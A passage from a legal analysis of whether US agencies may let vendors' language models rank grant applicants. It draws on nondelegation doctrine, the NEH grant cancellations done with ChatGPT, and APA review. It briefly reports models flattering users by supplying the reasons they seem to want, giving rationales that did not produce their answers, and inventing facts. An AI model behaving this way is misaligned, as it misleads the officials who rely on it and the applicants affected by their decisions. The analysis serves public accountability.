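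This objection usually applies poorly to an AI vendor. The vendor earns the same fee whichever applicant receives the housing grant, and it doesn't compete with either of them. It may want its model to avoid answers that embarrass the company, but that interest doesn't obviously favour either applicant. An applicant for a discretionary grant may also struggle to show a property right in the money.

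Some contracts would create a more direct conflict. If the agency paid the vendor a share of the money saved through refusals, the vendor would profit from each refusal. If a procurement office used the vendor's model to score bids for a contract the vendor wanted, the situation would closely resemble *Carter Coal*, because one competitor's product would be used to evaluate the others. Even so, *Sunshine Anthracite* allowed self-interested coal companies to advise an agency that made the final decision. The vendor's stake therefore poses the greatest constitutional risk when its model's output takes effect without an official's approval.

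### Doubts about the doctrine itself

Volokh (2023), in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, argues that judges and scholars have treated several different rules as one. Some determine whether Congress may give up a particular power, some whether the recipient may exercise it, and others whether its use will be unjust. In Volokh's view, none of these rules forbids delegation to private parties as such, and courts should look at specific problems, such as bias or a lack of constraints, which can also make a delegation to a public body unlawful.

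Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority in *Consumers' Research* but wrote separately to question whether the private nondelegation doctrine is "viable and independent", according to the Congressional Research Service. She is only one justice, and the majority applied the doctrine, but a litigant who relied on it alone would be taking a risk.

If courts followed Volokh, a challenge to the housing system would depend less on the fact that the vendor is a private company. The applicant would have to show that the agency's instructions gave the model too much freedom, or that the model was biased. Evidence that the model's rankings change from run to run, or that its priorities reverse after an upgrade, would be relevant to the first claim. A model built by a government laboratory with the same hidden weighting could face much the same objections.

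### Three versions of the housing-grant system

Suppose the model recommends funding B, and a caseworker must approve the recommendation before either applicant gets a letter. *Consumers' Research* and *Sunshine Anthracite* both support this design, and a constitutional challenge would very probably fail even if the caseworker had never rejected a recommendation. On separate grounds, the agency's statute might still forbid it to delegate the choice, or a court might find the decision inadequately reasoned. The caseworker does need real authority to refuse. If the software let them correct factual errors but not change the ranking, they would be in much the same position as the FTC when it could not question the horseshoe rule.

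In a second version, the recommendation takes effect after 14 days unless an official stops it. This resembles the FCC's procedure but lacks its most important step, because no official has reviewed or adopted anything before the 14 days begin. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure after finding that the FCC had already approved the figures by other means, and it never held that silence alone amounts to approval. An applicant could therefore argue that the housing agency never approved the recommendation.

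The agency would reply that nothing happens to the applicant during the 14 days, when officials can block any recommendation. Horse owners don't have that protection because their penalties apply immediately. The Sixth Circuit gave weight to an agency's power to intervene, so it would probably be more receptive to this reply than the Fifth, which objected to private action without the agency's approval. The agency could avoid most of the uncertainty by having an official sign each day's list. The signature might satisfy the "regardless of how freely given" standard even if the official barely read the list, which would leave applicants no better off.

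Fully automatic denial is the riskiest of the three. The model ranks A second, the system sends A a refusal, and an official looks at the file only if A appeals. The Fifth Circuit's objection applies here with some force, because the refusal takes effect before anyone reviews it. Many applicants won't appeal, and if the agency pays B the same day, A may win the appeal after the money is gone.

The agency could argue that refusing a grant is less coercive than searching a barn or imposing a fine, which the Fifth Circuit treated as core executive functions. That might persuade some judges, although deciding who receives public money under a federal statute is also a governmental task. A more basic defence is that no private party made the decision.

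### Can software be a delegate?

That defence is convincing if the agency set the weights itself and ordinary software applied them, because then no private party governed anyone, even though no official saw A's file. It is weaker if the agency gave a vendor's model the words "greatest need" and let it send refusals.

The model itself probably could not be the delegate. The Congressional Research Service says the doctrine covers grants of power to an individual or entity outside the government. The coal producers, the telephone fund's administrator and the horseracing Authority were all people or corporations that could accept a power and answer to a supervisor.

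The courts' test for telling public bodies from private ones was also designed for organisations. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by special law to further governmental objectives and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. A model has no directors, so a court would more naturally treat it as a tool and ask whether the vendor behind it had received governmental power.

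The agency would say that the vendor had not exercised governmental power, because it sold a general product and never considered A's application. Publishers of medical textbooks also influence disability decisions, and nobody thinks that they exercise such power. An applicant could respond that rule-makers rarely consider individual cases, and that the producers in *Carter Coal* didn't need to know each miner to set wages. But those producers knew that they were setting wages. A vendor that tuned its model to give helpful answers may not have known that it was influencing housing priorities, which makes it harder to say that the agency had delegated the choice of priorities to the vendor.

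The vendor's continuing control could strengthen the applicant's case. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, replaces it during the programme and can block outputs under its usage policy, it has more say over the agency's decisions than a publisher has over a textbook it has already sold. An agency can better argue that the decisions are its own if it runs a fixed copy on its own machines and has tested and adopted the way the model ranks applicants. None of the Supreme Court or horseracing cases involved software, so a court could rule either way. If it accepted that the model was only a tool, the applicant would have no private nondelegation claim, however much the vendor's tuning had influenced the refusal.

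## May a US agency hand its own discretion to a vendor's model?

An arrangement that the Constitution allows can still violate the statute that created the programme. In the coal and horseracing disputes, Congress had written the private body's role into law, and the courts had to decide whether the Constitution allowed that. In the housing example, Congress gave the grant money to an agency and never mentioned a vendor or a model. An applicant can therefore argue that Congress didn't authorise a model to rank people, even while conceding that it could have.

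This argument concerns subdelegation, in which an agency passes on power that the legislature gave it. Whether a statute permits this is a question of interpretation, so since *Loper Bright* courts owe no deference to an agency's claim that its statute does. If the statute doesn't permit it, Congress can cure the defect by amending the statute, which it couldn't do if the defect were constitutional.

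### Insiders and outsiders

The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 directed the FCC to decide which parts of their networks established telephone companies had to lease to competitors, considering whether competitors would be impaired without them. The FCC found that competitors generally needed the switches that served homes and small businesses, but it let state utility commissions decide otherwise for particular markets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. USTA*, a brief to the Supreme Court, describes the duty to lease these switches and some transmission links as "subject to state commission determinations".

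The Act neither allowed nor forbade this. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, recalls finding the earlier cases "a confusing mess" as a law clerk at the time. Some had forbidden such arrangements, and others had treated them as an implied part of the agency's power. Judge Stephen Williams's opinion based the answer on who receives the power. Under his test, courts presume that an agency may let its own subordinates decide, unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise, but may not let outsiders decide unless Congress has affirmatively authorised it. The FCC could not point to any such authorisation, so the court struck down the rules. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

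The court's main reason was accountability. An agency plainly remains responsible for its subordinates' decisions, but the public can't easily tell whom to blame when an outsider decides. Outsiders also might not share the agency's national outlook. The court treated even state commissions, which are public regulators with their own legal duties, as outsiders, so a software company certainly counts as one.

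An agency may still involve outsiders in three ways. It may make its approval depend on another body's decision if the two are reasonably connected, as when a housing agency funds a shelter only after the local fire authority has approved the building. It may have outsiders gather facts. It may also take their advice, including on policy, as long as it makes the final decision. But the D.C. Circuit warned that an agency can't rubber-stamp other people's decisions and call them advice, and that a vague claim to final authority doesn't make this lawful.

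In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Stanton* (1999), which the D.C. Circuit has cited, a district court held that the National Park Service had unlawfully left the management of a protected river in Nebraska to a local council. The Service had kept too little control because it could terminate the agreement but had no real power to review the council's decisions. An agency that could respond to a bad ranking only by cancelling its subscription to the model would have a similar problem.

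### Is a model's recommendation advice?

Much of a model's work for a housing agency is gathering facts. It can find the date of an application or the deadline in an eviction notice, and a forecast of who will be sleeping outside within a month is at least meant to be factual. A ranking by "greatest need" also includes a judgment about how much weight to give time spent waiting. The ranking can only be advice, so an official has to make the final decision.

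The statutory rule on how closely an agency must review outside advice looks stricter than the constitutional one. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court required only that the agency approve the advice, however readily. Under the statutory rule, the D.C. Circuit requires more than a rubber stamp. If a caseworker signs recommendations unread, the agency may therefore satisfy the Constitution but still violate its statute.

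The agency would reply that the Supreme Court has also warned against drawing strong conclusions from a low rejection rate, and a lower court might apply that warning to statutory claims. The applicant would answer that the Court was describing the limit of what Congress may permit, and that a particular statute can require more. The Supreme Court has not settled the point. The D.C. Circuit's decision binds only the courts below it, although courts elsewhere have drawn on it.

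The applicant's greater difficulty, as under the private nondelegation doctrine, is identifying an outsider who received the agency's power. If a court sees the model as a tool that the agency's own staff use, then the staff are still deciding, which the agency may presumably let them do. The applicant would have to argue that the power had passed to the vendor.

### Work that agencies may not contract out

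Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, forbids agencies to contract out "inherently governmental functions". The FAR's long-standing definition of these functions includes exercising discretion in applying government authority and making value judgments in decisions for the government. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 has a similar definition, which expressly covers judgments about monetary transactions and entitlements. Gathering information for officials and advising them normally fall outside the ban.

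The White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) set out a fuller test in its Policy Letter 11-01 (2011). Under that test, a contractor may not exercise discretion that commits the government to one of several possible courses of action unless existing policies limit the range of acceptable decisions and officials oversee the work meaningfully, giving final approval where necessary.

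Suppose the housing agency hired a consultant to pick the winners, with only the words "greatest need" as guidance. The consultant would be deciding for the government how to weigh severity against waiting, a decision the letter reserves for officials. If the agency instead fixed the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and an official checked the results, the consultant could lawfully do the scoring.

It is doubtful that the ban applies in the same way to software. The long-standing text of subpart 7.5 covers contracts for services and does not mention AI models. A licensed copy that runs on the agency's own machines looks more like a product. A model that the vendor hosts, monitors and updates looks more like a service, but even then nobody at the vendor ranks the applicants. A cautious agency could sensibly ask whether it would be allowed to hire a person for the same task, with the same instructions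 and supervision, though neither document clearly requires this. The government has been rewriting the whole FAR since 2025, and it is not confirmed that the new text keeps this wording.

Even if the ban applies, it may not help the applicant much. The FAR describes its definition as a matter of policy rather than law, and the OFPP letter says it is not intended to create rights that people can enforce in court. An applicant could cite both as evidence that the executive branch treats value judgments as work for officials, but probably couldn't win on them alone.

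### The humanities grants

A recent case shows how one court responded when officials let a commercial model sort grants. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (7 May 2026), Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Congress gave its chairperson the power to award grants after advice from a council made up of the chairperson and 26 private citizens. The cancellations in April 2025 were largely the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that the President had created by executive order that January.

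Following orders from the President to end funding for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and several other subjects, NEH staff had already rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over. Neither had any experience of government, grant-making or the humanities. Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and then used ChatGPT to look for more candidates among the grants staff had rated "not applicable".

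For each grant, Fox pasted the short description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox also told ChatGPT to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted not knowing how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience, for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read literature about war, on the ground that the programme focused on veterans. No one at NEH or DOGE had written a rule that distinguished the two veterans' projects.

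Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets and merged them with the staff ratings to make the final lists. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE ended solely because this process identified them as DEI. DOGE ended the others because they dated from the Biden administration. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) therefore overstates the model's role when it says that DOGE relied on ChatGPT's outputs to end all of the more than 1,400 grants. Even the figure of 1,057 doesn't show how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT, since the lists also drew on the staff's ratings.

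### Who decided?

The cancellation letters carried the name of NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who later testified that he was "the final decider". McMahon found that the evidence ruled this out. McDonald had emailed DOGE asking it to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh refused his request. DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside NEH. Nobody had told McDonald that ChatGPT was involved.

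McMahon also found it significant that McDonald couldn't explain why some grants stayed on the list to keep while similar ones went. In her view, someone who can't explain such differences isn't exercising meaningful authority. An applicant could cite that reasoning against a caseworker who signs a model's ranking without knowing why B came first. The comparison isn't exact, because DOGE had overruled McDonald, while the caseworker may be free to reject the ranking.

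The judge did not object to frequent agreement in itself. NEH's chairs had normally accepted more than 90% of the council's recommendations because they trusted the expert review behind them. But Congress had prescribed the council's role, and the chair could reject its recommendations. A housing agency that accepted its model's recommendations just as often would have a weaker defence, because its statute gives the model no role.

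McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because the government had penalised grantees for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for their perceived association with the previous administration. They violated Fifth Amendment equal protection because the government had used race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics to select grants for cancellation. And they were *ultra vires*, or beyond legal power, because DOGE had made the decisions and no statute gave it authority over NEH grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not order it to pay out the money.

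The third ground is the closest to subdelegation, but it was DOGE that had taken over the chairman's power. OpenAI, the vendor of ChatGPT, was not a defendant, and the court did not address whether OpenAI's tuning had shaped the results. DOGE took the decision away from the head of NEH, who objected, whereas a housing agency would be adopting a model willingly.

The plaintiffs got the evidence of who had decided only through discovery, the court process that makes the other side hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The government had first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In July 2025, before discovery, McMahon held that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE acted without authority. About 3,700 more documents and several depositions later supplied the missing evidence. Courts normally review an agency's decision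 on the record the agency compiles, so an applicant who suspects rubber-stamping may never see the emails that would prove it.

### "The Government's own"

The government argued that any classification of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The government couldn't name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared a grant. Fox had also defended some of the classifications under oath, including that of a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. McMahon wrote that once the government adopts such classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

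If a housing agency's model favoured one ethnic group and the agency refused grants to others as a result, this reasoning should prevent the agency from blaming the model for the discrimination. An agency that hadn't asked about a protected characteristic might still argue that it didn't intend to discriminate, which Fox could not plausibly argue.

However, the same reasoning could weaken a subdelegation claim. If the model's output belongs to the government, the agency can argue that no outsider has decided anything. Ascher thinks the main lesson of the case is that language models are tools, and an agency doesn't subdelegate its power to a tool.

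In the judgment, McMahon attributed ChatGPT's classifications to the government, but she refused to attribute DOGE's decisions to McDonald just because McDonald's name was on the letters. A court can therefore hold the government responsible for an action without finding that the right official took it. An applicant could accept that the housing agency is responsible for the refusal and still argue that the official Congress intended to make the decision never made it.

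### Who decided what "DEI" meant?

McMahon wrote that DOGE had "defined the operative viewpoint-based criterion", which was whether a grant related at all to DEI. DOGE did choose the subject and set a very low threshold with the words "at all", but it left the meaning of "DEI" to ChatGPT. McMahon found that many of the answers fitted no coherent definition of DEI, and suspected that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons it inferred the user wanted.

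She didn't have to decide who had supplied the definition. Her First Amendment ruling depended on the government's intent to punish a viewpoint, not on whether it had correctly judged which grants expressed that viewpoint. When the government argued that each grant needed individual examination, she replied that it made no difference whether the label was correct.

It would make a difference in a subdelegation case. Suppose the housing agency's authorised official asks a model whether each household is "in great need" and funds those that get a yes. Nobody has usurped the official's power, and the criterion comes from Congress. The official has adopted every answer, so the agency is responsible for them. But the model has determined how much a long wait counts towards "great need", and the judgment doesn't establish whether the official makes that choice by adopting the answers.

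A court could reasonably hold that it does. Officials have always applied vague words without listing the weight they give each factor, and Congress presumably knows that they use reference books and software. An official who sees the model's answers, understands roughly what drives them and can reject them has arguably exercised the discretion that Congress granted. Under *U.S. Telecom*, the answers would count as advice that the agency accepted.

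The opposing argument is strongest when the official couldn't say what the model meant by "need", as Fox couldn't say what ChatGPT meant by DEI. An official who doesn't know which criterion the model applied has no basis for agreeing with it, and approval comes close to the rubber stamp that the D.C. Circuit ruled out. A court would still have to accept either that the vendor was an outsider that made the decision, or that a statute can require an official to exercise judgment even when no outsider has received any power. *U.S. Telecom* supports the first theory only by analogy, and McMahon's judgment supports the second only indirectly.

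An agency can avoid most of this uncertainty by defining the term itself. If it tells the model what counts as need and how much weight to give each factor, and checks a sample of the results, the model's work becomes closer to the fact-gathering that *U.S. Telecom* allows. At NEH, even a one-paragraph definition of DEI would have given McDonald a standard for rejecting the whaling museum's entry, although it would not have given DOGE any authority or made the viewpoint test constitutional.

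### The APA claim and the appeal

The court in the NEH case did not rule on whether using ChatGPT in this way was arbitrary and capricious. In July 2025, McMahon had found the plaintiffs likely to succeed under the APA to the extent that their claim rested on the First Amendment violation. However, two emergency orders the Supreme Court issued in 2025, one before that ruling and one after it, suggest that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. One group of plaintiffs conceded that these orders appeared to rule out their APA claims for now. McMahon left the claims undecided because they would have brought the plaintiffs no further relief.

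A rejected housing applicant would probably sue under the APA instead. McMahon could consider a claim outside the APA that DOGE had exceeded its powers, but only because the plaintiffs had no adequate alternative, partly because DOGE may not count as an "agency" under that Act. A housing agency plainly would, so the applicant could ask a court to set the refusal aside under the APA as beyond the agency's statutory authority. The applicant would also have no grant agreement that the government could call a contract.

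The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which still listed the case as ongoing as of its last docket update on 27 August. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the equal protection question as before that court. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal about closed NEH offices and programmes, for which ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) gave an argument date of 29 May 2026. No decision in either appeal is confirmed. The Second Circuit could uphold the judgment on the First Amendment alone, which would leave McMahon's findings about decisive authority without an appeals court's endorsement. In the meantime, her judgment doesn't bind other judges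 because it is a district court decision.

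## When is reliance on a model arbitrary and capricious?

In the United States, a rejected applicant's best claim is probably that the agency did not reason properly. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the applicant must show that the agency considered the wrong factors, missed something important or cannot explain its choice, but need not prove that the agency transferred any power to the vendor.

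Courts usually apply the test from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, then withdrew the order because most carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held the withdrawal arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court said a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view. Judges may not substitute their own preference for the agency's, but they must be able to find a rational connection between the facts and its decision.

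### How tuning could lead to each fault

Suppose that tuning has left a model with a slight preference for people who write well. Applicant B moves up the ranking because B's letter is fluent and A's is not. Fluency has nothing to do with need, so the agency has relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider. Such a preference is plausible, since every model in Facchini's funding experiment gave more to founders with elite degrees. A vendor's wish to avoid embarrassment could cause a similar problem if it made the model less likely to recommend people with criminal records.

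Improper factors can also come from the data a vendor collects before tuning. Salem points out in *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that commercial models learn partly from forums and comment sections, which often contain racist remarks, and that licence terms often keep agencies from inspecting the data. Goodwin and Salem argue in *FAR from the APA* (Notice & Comment) that when a model relies on an improper factor, the agency using it has "effectively done so as well". That argument is untested under the APA, although the judge in the NEH case treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own for First Amendment purposes.

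But this ground does little to address the housing agency's main problem. If "need" covers both severity and waiting time, a model that gives severity a weight of 0.8 uses only permitted factors, and so does one that gives it 0.7. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 Note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a more extreme case, in which a statute requires an agency to consider three factors and the agency feeds data on all three into a model, but the model puts 99.99% of its weight on two of them. A court could call that a complete failure to consider an important aspect of the problem, if someone could prove how the model weighted the factors.

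Models can also miss important aspects of a problem in more ordinary ways. A model tuned to avoid disturbing detail might leave the worst of a domestic violence history out of a summary. The narrow reading of "basic life needs" in the Polish disability study is another example. Coglianese's *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* describes how DOGE staff asked a language model to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts that were not "directly supporting patient care", then considered cancelling them. The model read the contracts' wording without weighing the pros and cons of outsourcing each service, and apparently flagged some contracts for critical safety equipment.

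An explanation contradicts the evidence if the model has invented a fact, such as an eviction notice that isn't in the file. Judges can catch this by comparing the decision letter with the file. Tuning that rewards answers people like contributes to subtler errors, because the model may support whatever the caseworker seems to believe. A caseworker who asks it to confirm that B has the stronger case may get a confident argument for B that omits unfavorable facts.

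Salem describes an implausible result from an algorithm that a software company built for Arkansas. It cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A current language model would be less likely to make that mistake, but it may not produce the same ranking twice, as Pokharel and colleagues found with small models. If an agency would have funded A on Monday and B on Tuesday from identical files, neither expertise nor a difference of view explains the result.

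A model upgrade could also make reliance arbitrary and capricious. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy. An agency could fail this test after an upgrade like the one that reversed priorities in the St. Louis experiment, because it might not notice any change. If the agency replied that it never had a policy on which household should come first, it would in effect admit that nobody there had decided.

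### Whose reasons are they?

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), an agency's lawyers cannot supply better reasons for a decision after it is made. Suppose a caseworker approves a model's recommendation to "fund B", A sues, and the agency's lawyers then ask the model why B came first. The model generates a persuasive paragraph about fairness to people who have waited. The court should disregard it, as it would an affidavit from the vendor's engineer, because nobody at the agency had that reason in mind when B got the money.

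The agency is better off if the model writes the paragraph first and the caseworker adopts it, because the reason then predates the decision and is officially the agency's own. That reason may still be a poor account of what happened because, as Salem notes, a model's stated rationale is not guaranteed to be what produced its answer. The letter could cite waiting time when B's fluent writing had changed the ranking.

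Salem compares this to pretext, which courts already police. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said a citizenship question on the 2020 census would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on and had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that an agency risks the same finding if it approves a model's choice without real scrutiny. Their example is a DOGE proposal that gave a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated plan to remove a regulation.

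The census case is only partly comparable. A caseworker who reads the model's paragraph, checks it against the file and agrees with it has concealed nothing, because the paragraph gives their actual reason for approving the grant. If nobody read it, the letter gives a reason that no one at the agency had considered, which is closer to a contrived reason. Even then, the applicant would need proof. The Supreme Court called the census case unusual, and it had evidence from outside the ordinary record that few applicants obtain.

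In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear." The Secretary of Agriculture had set the fees that firms could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, and the firms alleged that he had neither heard nor read their evidence. The Court let assistants gather and analyse evidence as long as the Secretary considered it, and a model could presumably do that work. The statute in *Morgan* required a full hearing, so it is unclear how far the rule applies to an informal decision on a grant. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court added that the lower court should never have let lawyers question the Secretary about how he had reached the decision. The firms therefore had little means of finding out whether he had considered their evidence, as the 1936 ruling required.

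A similar rule protects people who comment on proposed regulations. Ascher and Lewis quote the D.C. Circuit's warning that an official who depends on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider those comments. The four models that Najera and colleagues tested seldom agreed on a comment's main argument. This disagreement doesn't prove that any one summary is severely skewed, but an agency that reads only one can't tell whether it is.

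### The older law on agency models

Agencies relied on computer models long before language models existed. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit reviewed limits on pollution from new coal-fired power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had chosen the limits partly by using an economic model to forecast how electricity companies would respond to different options. The court upheld the limits. It accepted that such models are imperfect and open to manipulation, but it relied on several safeguards: the agency discloses its assumptions and data, considers comments on them and admits uncertainty, and responsibility for the policy stays with "the agency rather than the computer".

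Other decisions that Ascher and Lewis collect require an agency to explain a model's assumptions and methodology, give a full analytical defence of any part that someone challenges, and remain aware of the model's limits. Agencies do sometimes lose such challenges. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the D.C. Circuit set aside a rule on treating waste from aluminium smelting because EPA had kept using a laboratory test that failed to predict what actually leached from the treated waste.

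These rules suit models whose parts correspond to things in the world. *Machine Rulemaking* cites *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), in which a court reviewed a model that projected the decline of beluga whales in Cook Inlet. The model included growth rates and an allowance for whales killed by orcas, and a judge could assess whether these were reasonable without understanding the mathematics. A language model has no such parts, so neither the agency nor the vendor can supply a comparable list of assumptions.

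Ascher and Lewis leave open the possibility that an agency could meet the older duty with a general model. They would have the agency explain how it chose the model, prompted it and validated the outputs, and why it considers them reliable. The agency can do all this without seeing inside the model. But if an applicant objects that the model undervalues waiting time, the agency can't fully defend an assumption it hasn't identified.

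If the agency estimated the model's implicit weights by testing it on invented applicants, the agency could defend or correct those weights, and a court could review that choice much as it reviewed the allowance for orcas. If the model's answers did not fit any stable set of weights, the agency would know that the model was unsuitable for ranking.

*Costle* also gives less support to a model that ranks people than to one that forecasts. EPA's model predicted the consequences of each option, and EPA then chose among them. A housing agency can do the same with a model that forecasts who will be sleeping outside within a month. But a model's recommendation of B also depends on how much weight is given to time spent waiting, and the court in *Costle* insisted that the agency remain responsible for choices of that kind.

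### Can test results stand in for an explanation?

*Machine Rulemaking* concludes that an agency can probably satisfy the APA formally with "second-order" data, meaning evidence about how the model was designed, trained and tested. It uses three hypothetical rules to explore the limits of this approach.

In one example, a model used by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) flags an unusual number of companies that lend securities for short periods. SEC staff confirm the pattern from past enforcement cases, so the resulting rule rests on ordinary reasons. In another, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) model predicts that oral drugs with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients will harm children. Nobody knows why they would, and past data doesn't confirm the prediction, so the FDA can defend its rule only by pointing to the model's good test results. In the last, the Social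 Security Administration lets a model approve the disability claims most likely to succeed and move the least likely ones down the queue.

The Note argues that careful design doesn't guarantee sensible results under the FDA and Social Security rules. Amazon spent four years on a recruiting model that learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's", and abandoned it because the team couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. A court that checked only whether the engineers had been careful might have approved the model. The Note therefore argues that second-order data may satisfy the APA's wording without achieving the transparency and rationality that Congress wanted.

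The Note also assumes that engineers can describe their design decisions. With a bought model, those engineers work for the vendor, and the agency may have no right to question them. Goodwin and Salem argue that the spirit of the APA requires, at a minimum, information about how the vendor trained the model, though the rules for commercial purchases make this hard to demand. This information would help less than they suggest. A list of the websites used in training could show that the data included racist remarks, but not that the model ranked A lower because of them. Tests on realistic files, with only the applicant's race or name changed, would be much better evidence, and an agency can usually run them without the vendor's help.

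Coglianese gives testing heavy weight, but only for repeatable tasks. When asked about the national air quality standard for ozone, ChatGPT recommended cutting it from 70 parts per billion to 60. Coglianese argues that EPA could not lawfully adopt the lower figure based on that answer. It would have to review the health evidence, compare alternatives (including the existing standard) and give its own reasons. But if testing shows that a tool outperforms people at a repeatable task, an agency may rely on it, and in Coglianese's view deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. This last claim seems too strong, because *State Farm* requires reasons, and an agency could have good ones, such as security or cost, for keeping a slightly less accurate method.

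Ranking housing applicants doesn't fit easily on either side of Coglianese's line between repeatable tasks and one-off policy decisions. The agency does it thousands of times, but it can't learn from experience whether 0.7 is the right weight for severity, because that is a value choice. Once the agency has adopted 0.7 and 0.3 as its policy, it can test whether the model follows them. If the model orders 470 of 500 pairs of applicants as the policy would, it is 94% accurate. Without a policy, the obvious benchmark is caseworkers' past decisions, but nobody adopted the weights behind those decisions either.

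Test results also go out of date when the vendor changes the model. *Machine Rulemaking* proposes yearly reports on error rates and odd results, and a right to challenge an agency's decision to keep using a model. Congress would probably have to create that right. Currently, people can petition an agency to repeal a rule that depends on a model and sue if it refuses, but courts review such refusals very deferentially.

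### Opaque officials and technical deference

An agency can reply that human judgment is opaque too. *Machine Rulemaking* quotes an earlier argument by Coglianese and David Lehr that the APA has never required courts to "peer into the minds of government administrators". In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court required a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before anyone could question officials who had made formal findings.

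Critics answer that officials face constraints that models don't. According to *Machine Rulemaking*, people who expect to explain themselves act more defensibly, and a caseworker would notice something was wrong if only claimants named Daniel ended up at the back of the queue. The example is less convincing for current language models, which could recognise the pattern if someone showed it to them, though a model that handles one file at a time never sees it. Salem adds that courts tolerate human opacity because they have no alternative, and that officials swear an oath, have whistleblower protection and work under freedom of information laws.

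Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* points out that in federal contract awards, a senior official can ask an evaluator to clarify or reconsider a rating, but with a proprietary system the agency may have neither the contractual right nor the technical ability to find out how it weighed the bids. This matters most when the agency has to defend a particular judgment. If the decision letter gives a good reason and nothing in the record reveals the model's influence, a court will probably never reach the issue of opacity.

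Agencies can also ask for deference on technical matters. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that certain long-term waste storage would release no radiation, and said judges should generally be most deferential when reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science. *Machine Rulemaking* doubts that this deference covers every use of AI. The FDA, for example, is expert in drugs but has no special knowledge of machine learning. The Court was also responding to the difficulty of the question, whereas an agency may use a complicated model to answer a simple one, such as the date of a claimant's last medical appointment.

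In the housing case, a court might give some of this deference to the forecast of who will be sleeping outside. It would not give it to the weight on waiting time, which is a policy choice rather than a prediction. Courts also respect agencies' policy choices, but only if the agency made the choice and can explain it.

### Repairing a tainted draft

An agency's safest defence is a record that would support the decision even if nobody had used a model. For negotiated contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the final choice to represent the responsible official's "independent judgment". The official may use other people's analysis but must document the reasons for any trade-off. Tillipman suggests that an official could fix much of the problem created by an opaque tool by independently working through the trade-off and tying it to the published criteria.

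A housing caseworker could do the same in a few lines. Under the agency's weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A's three-point lead on severity is worth 2.1 and B's eight-point lead on waiting is worth 2.4, so B gets the grant. If the caseworker took the scores from the files, an invented detail elsewhere in the model's summary doesn't affect the result. Under the APA, courts must take account of whether an error was prejudicial, so a mistake in a draft usually won't undo a decision that didn't depend on it.

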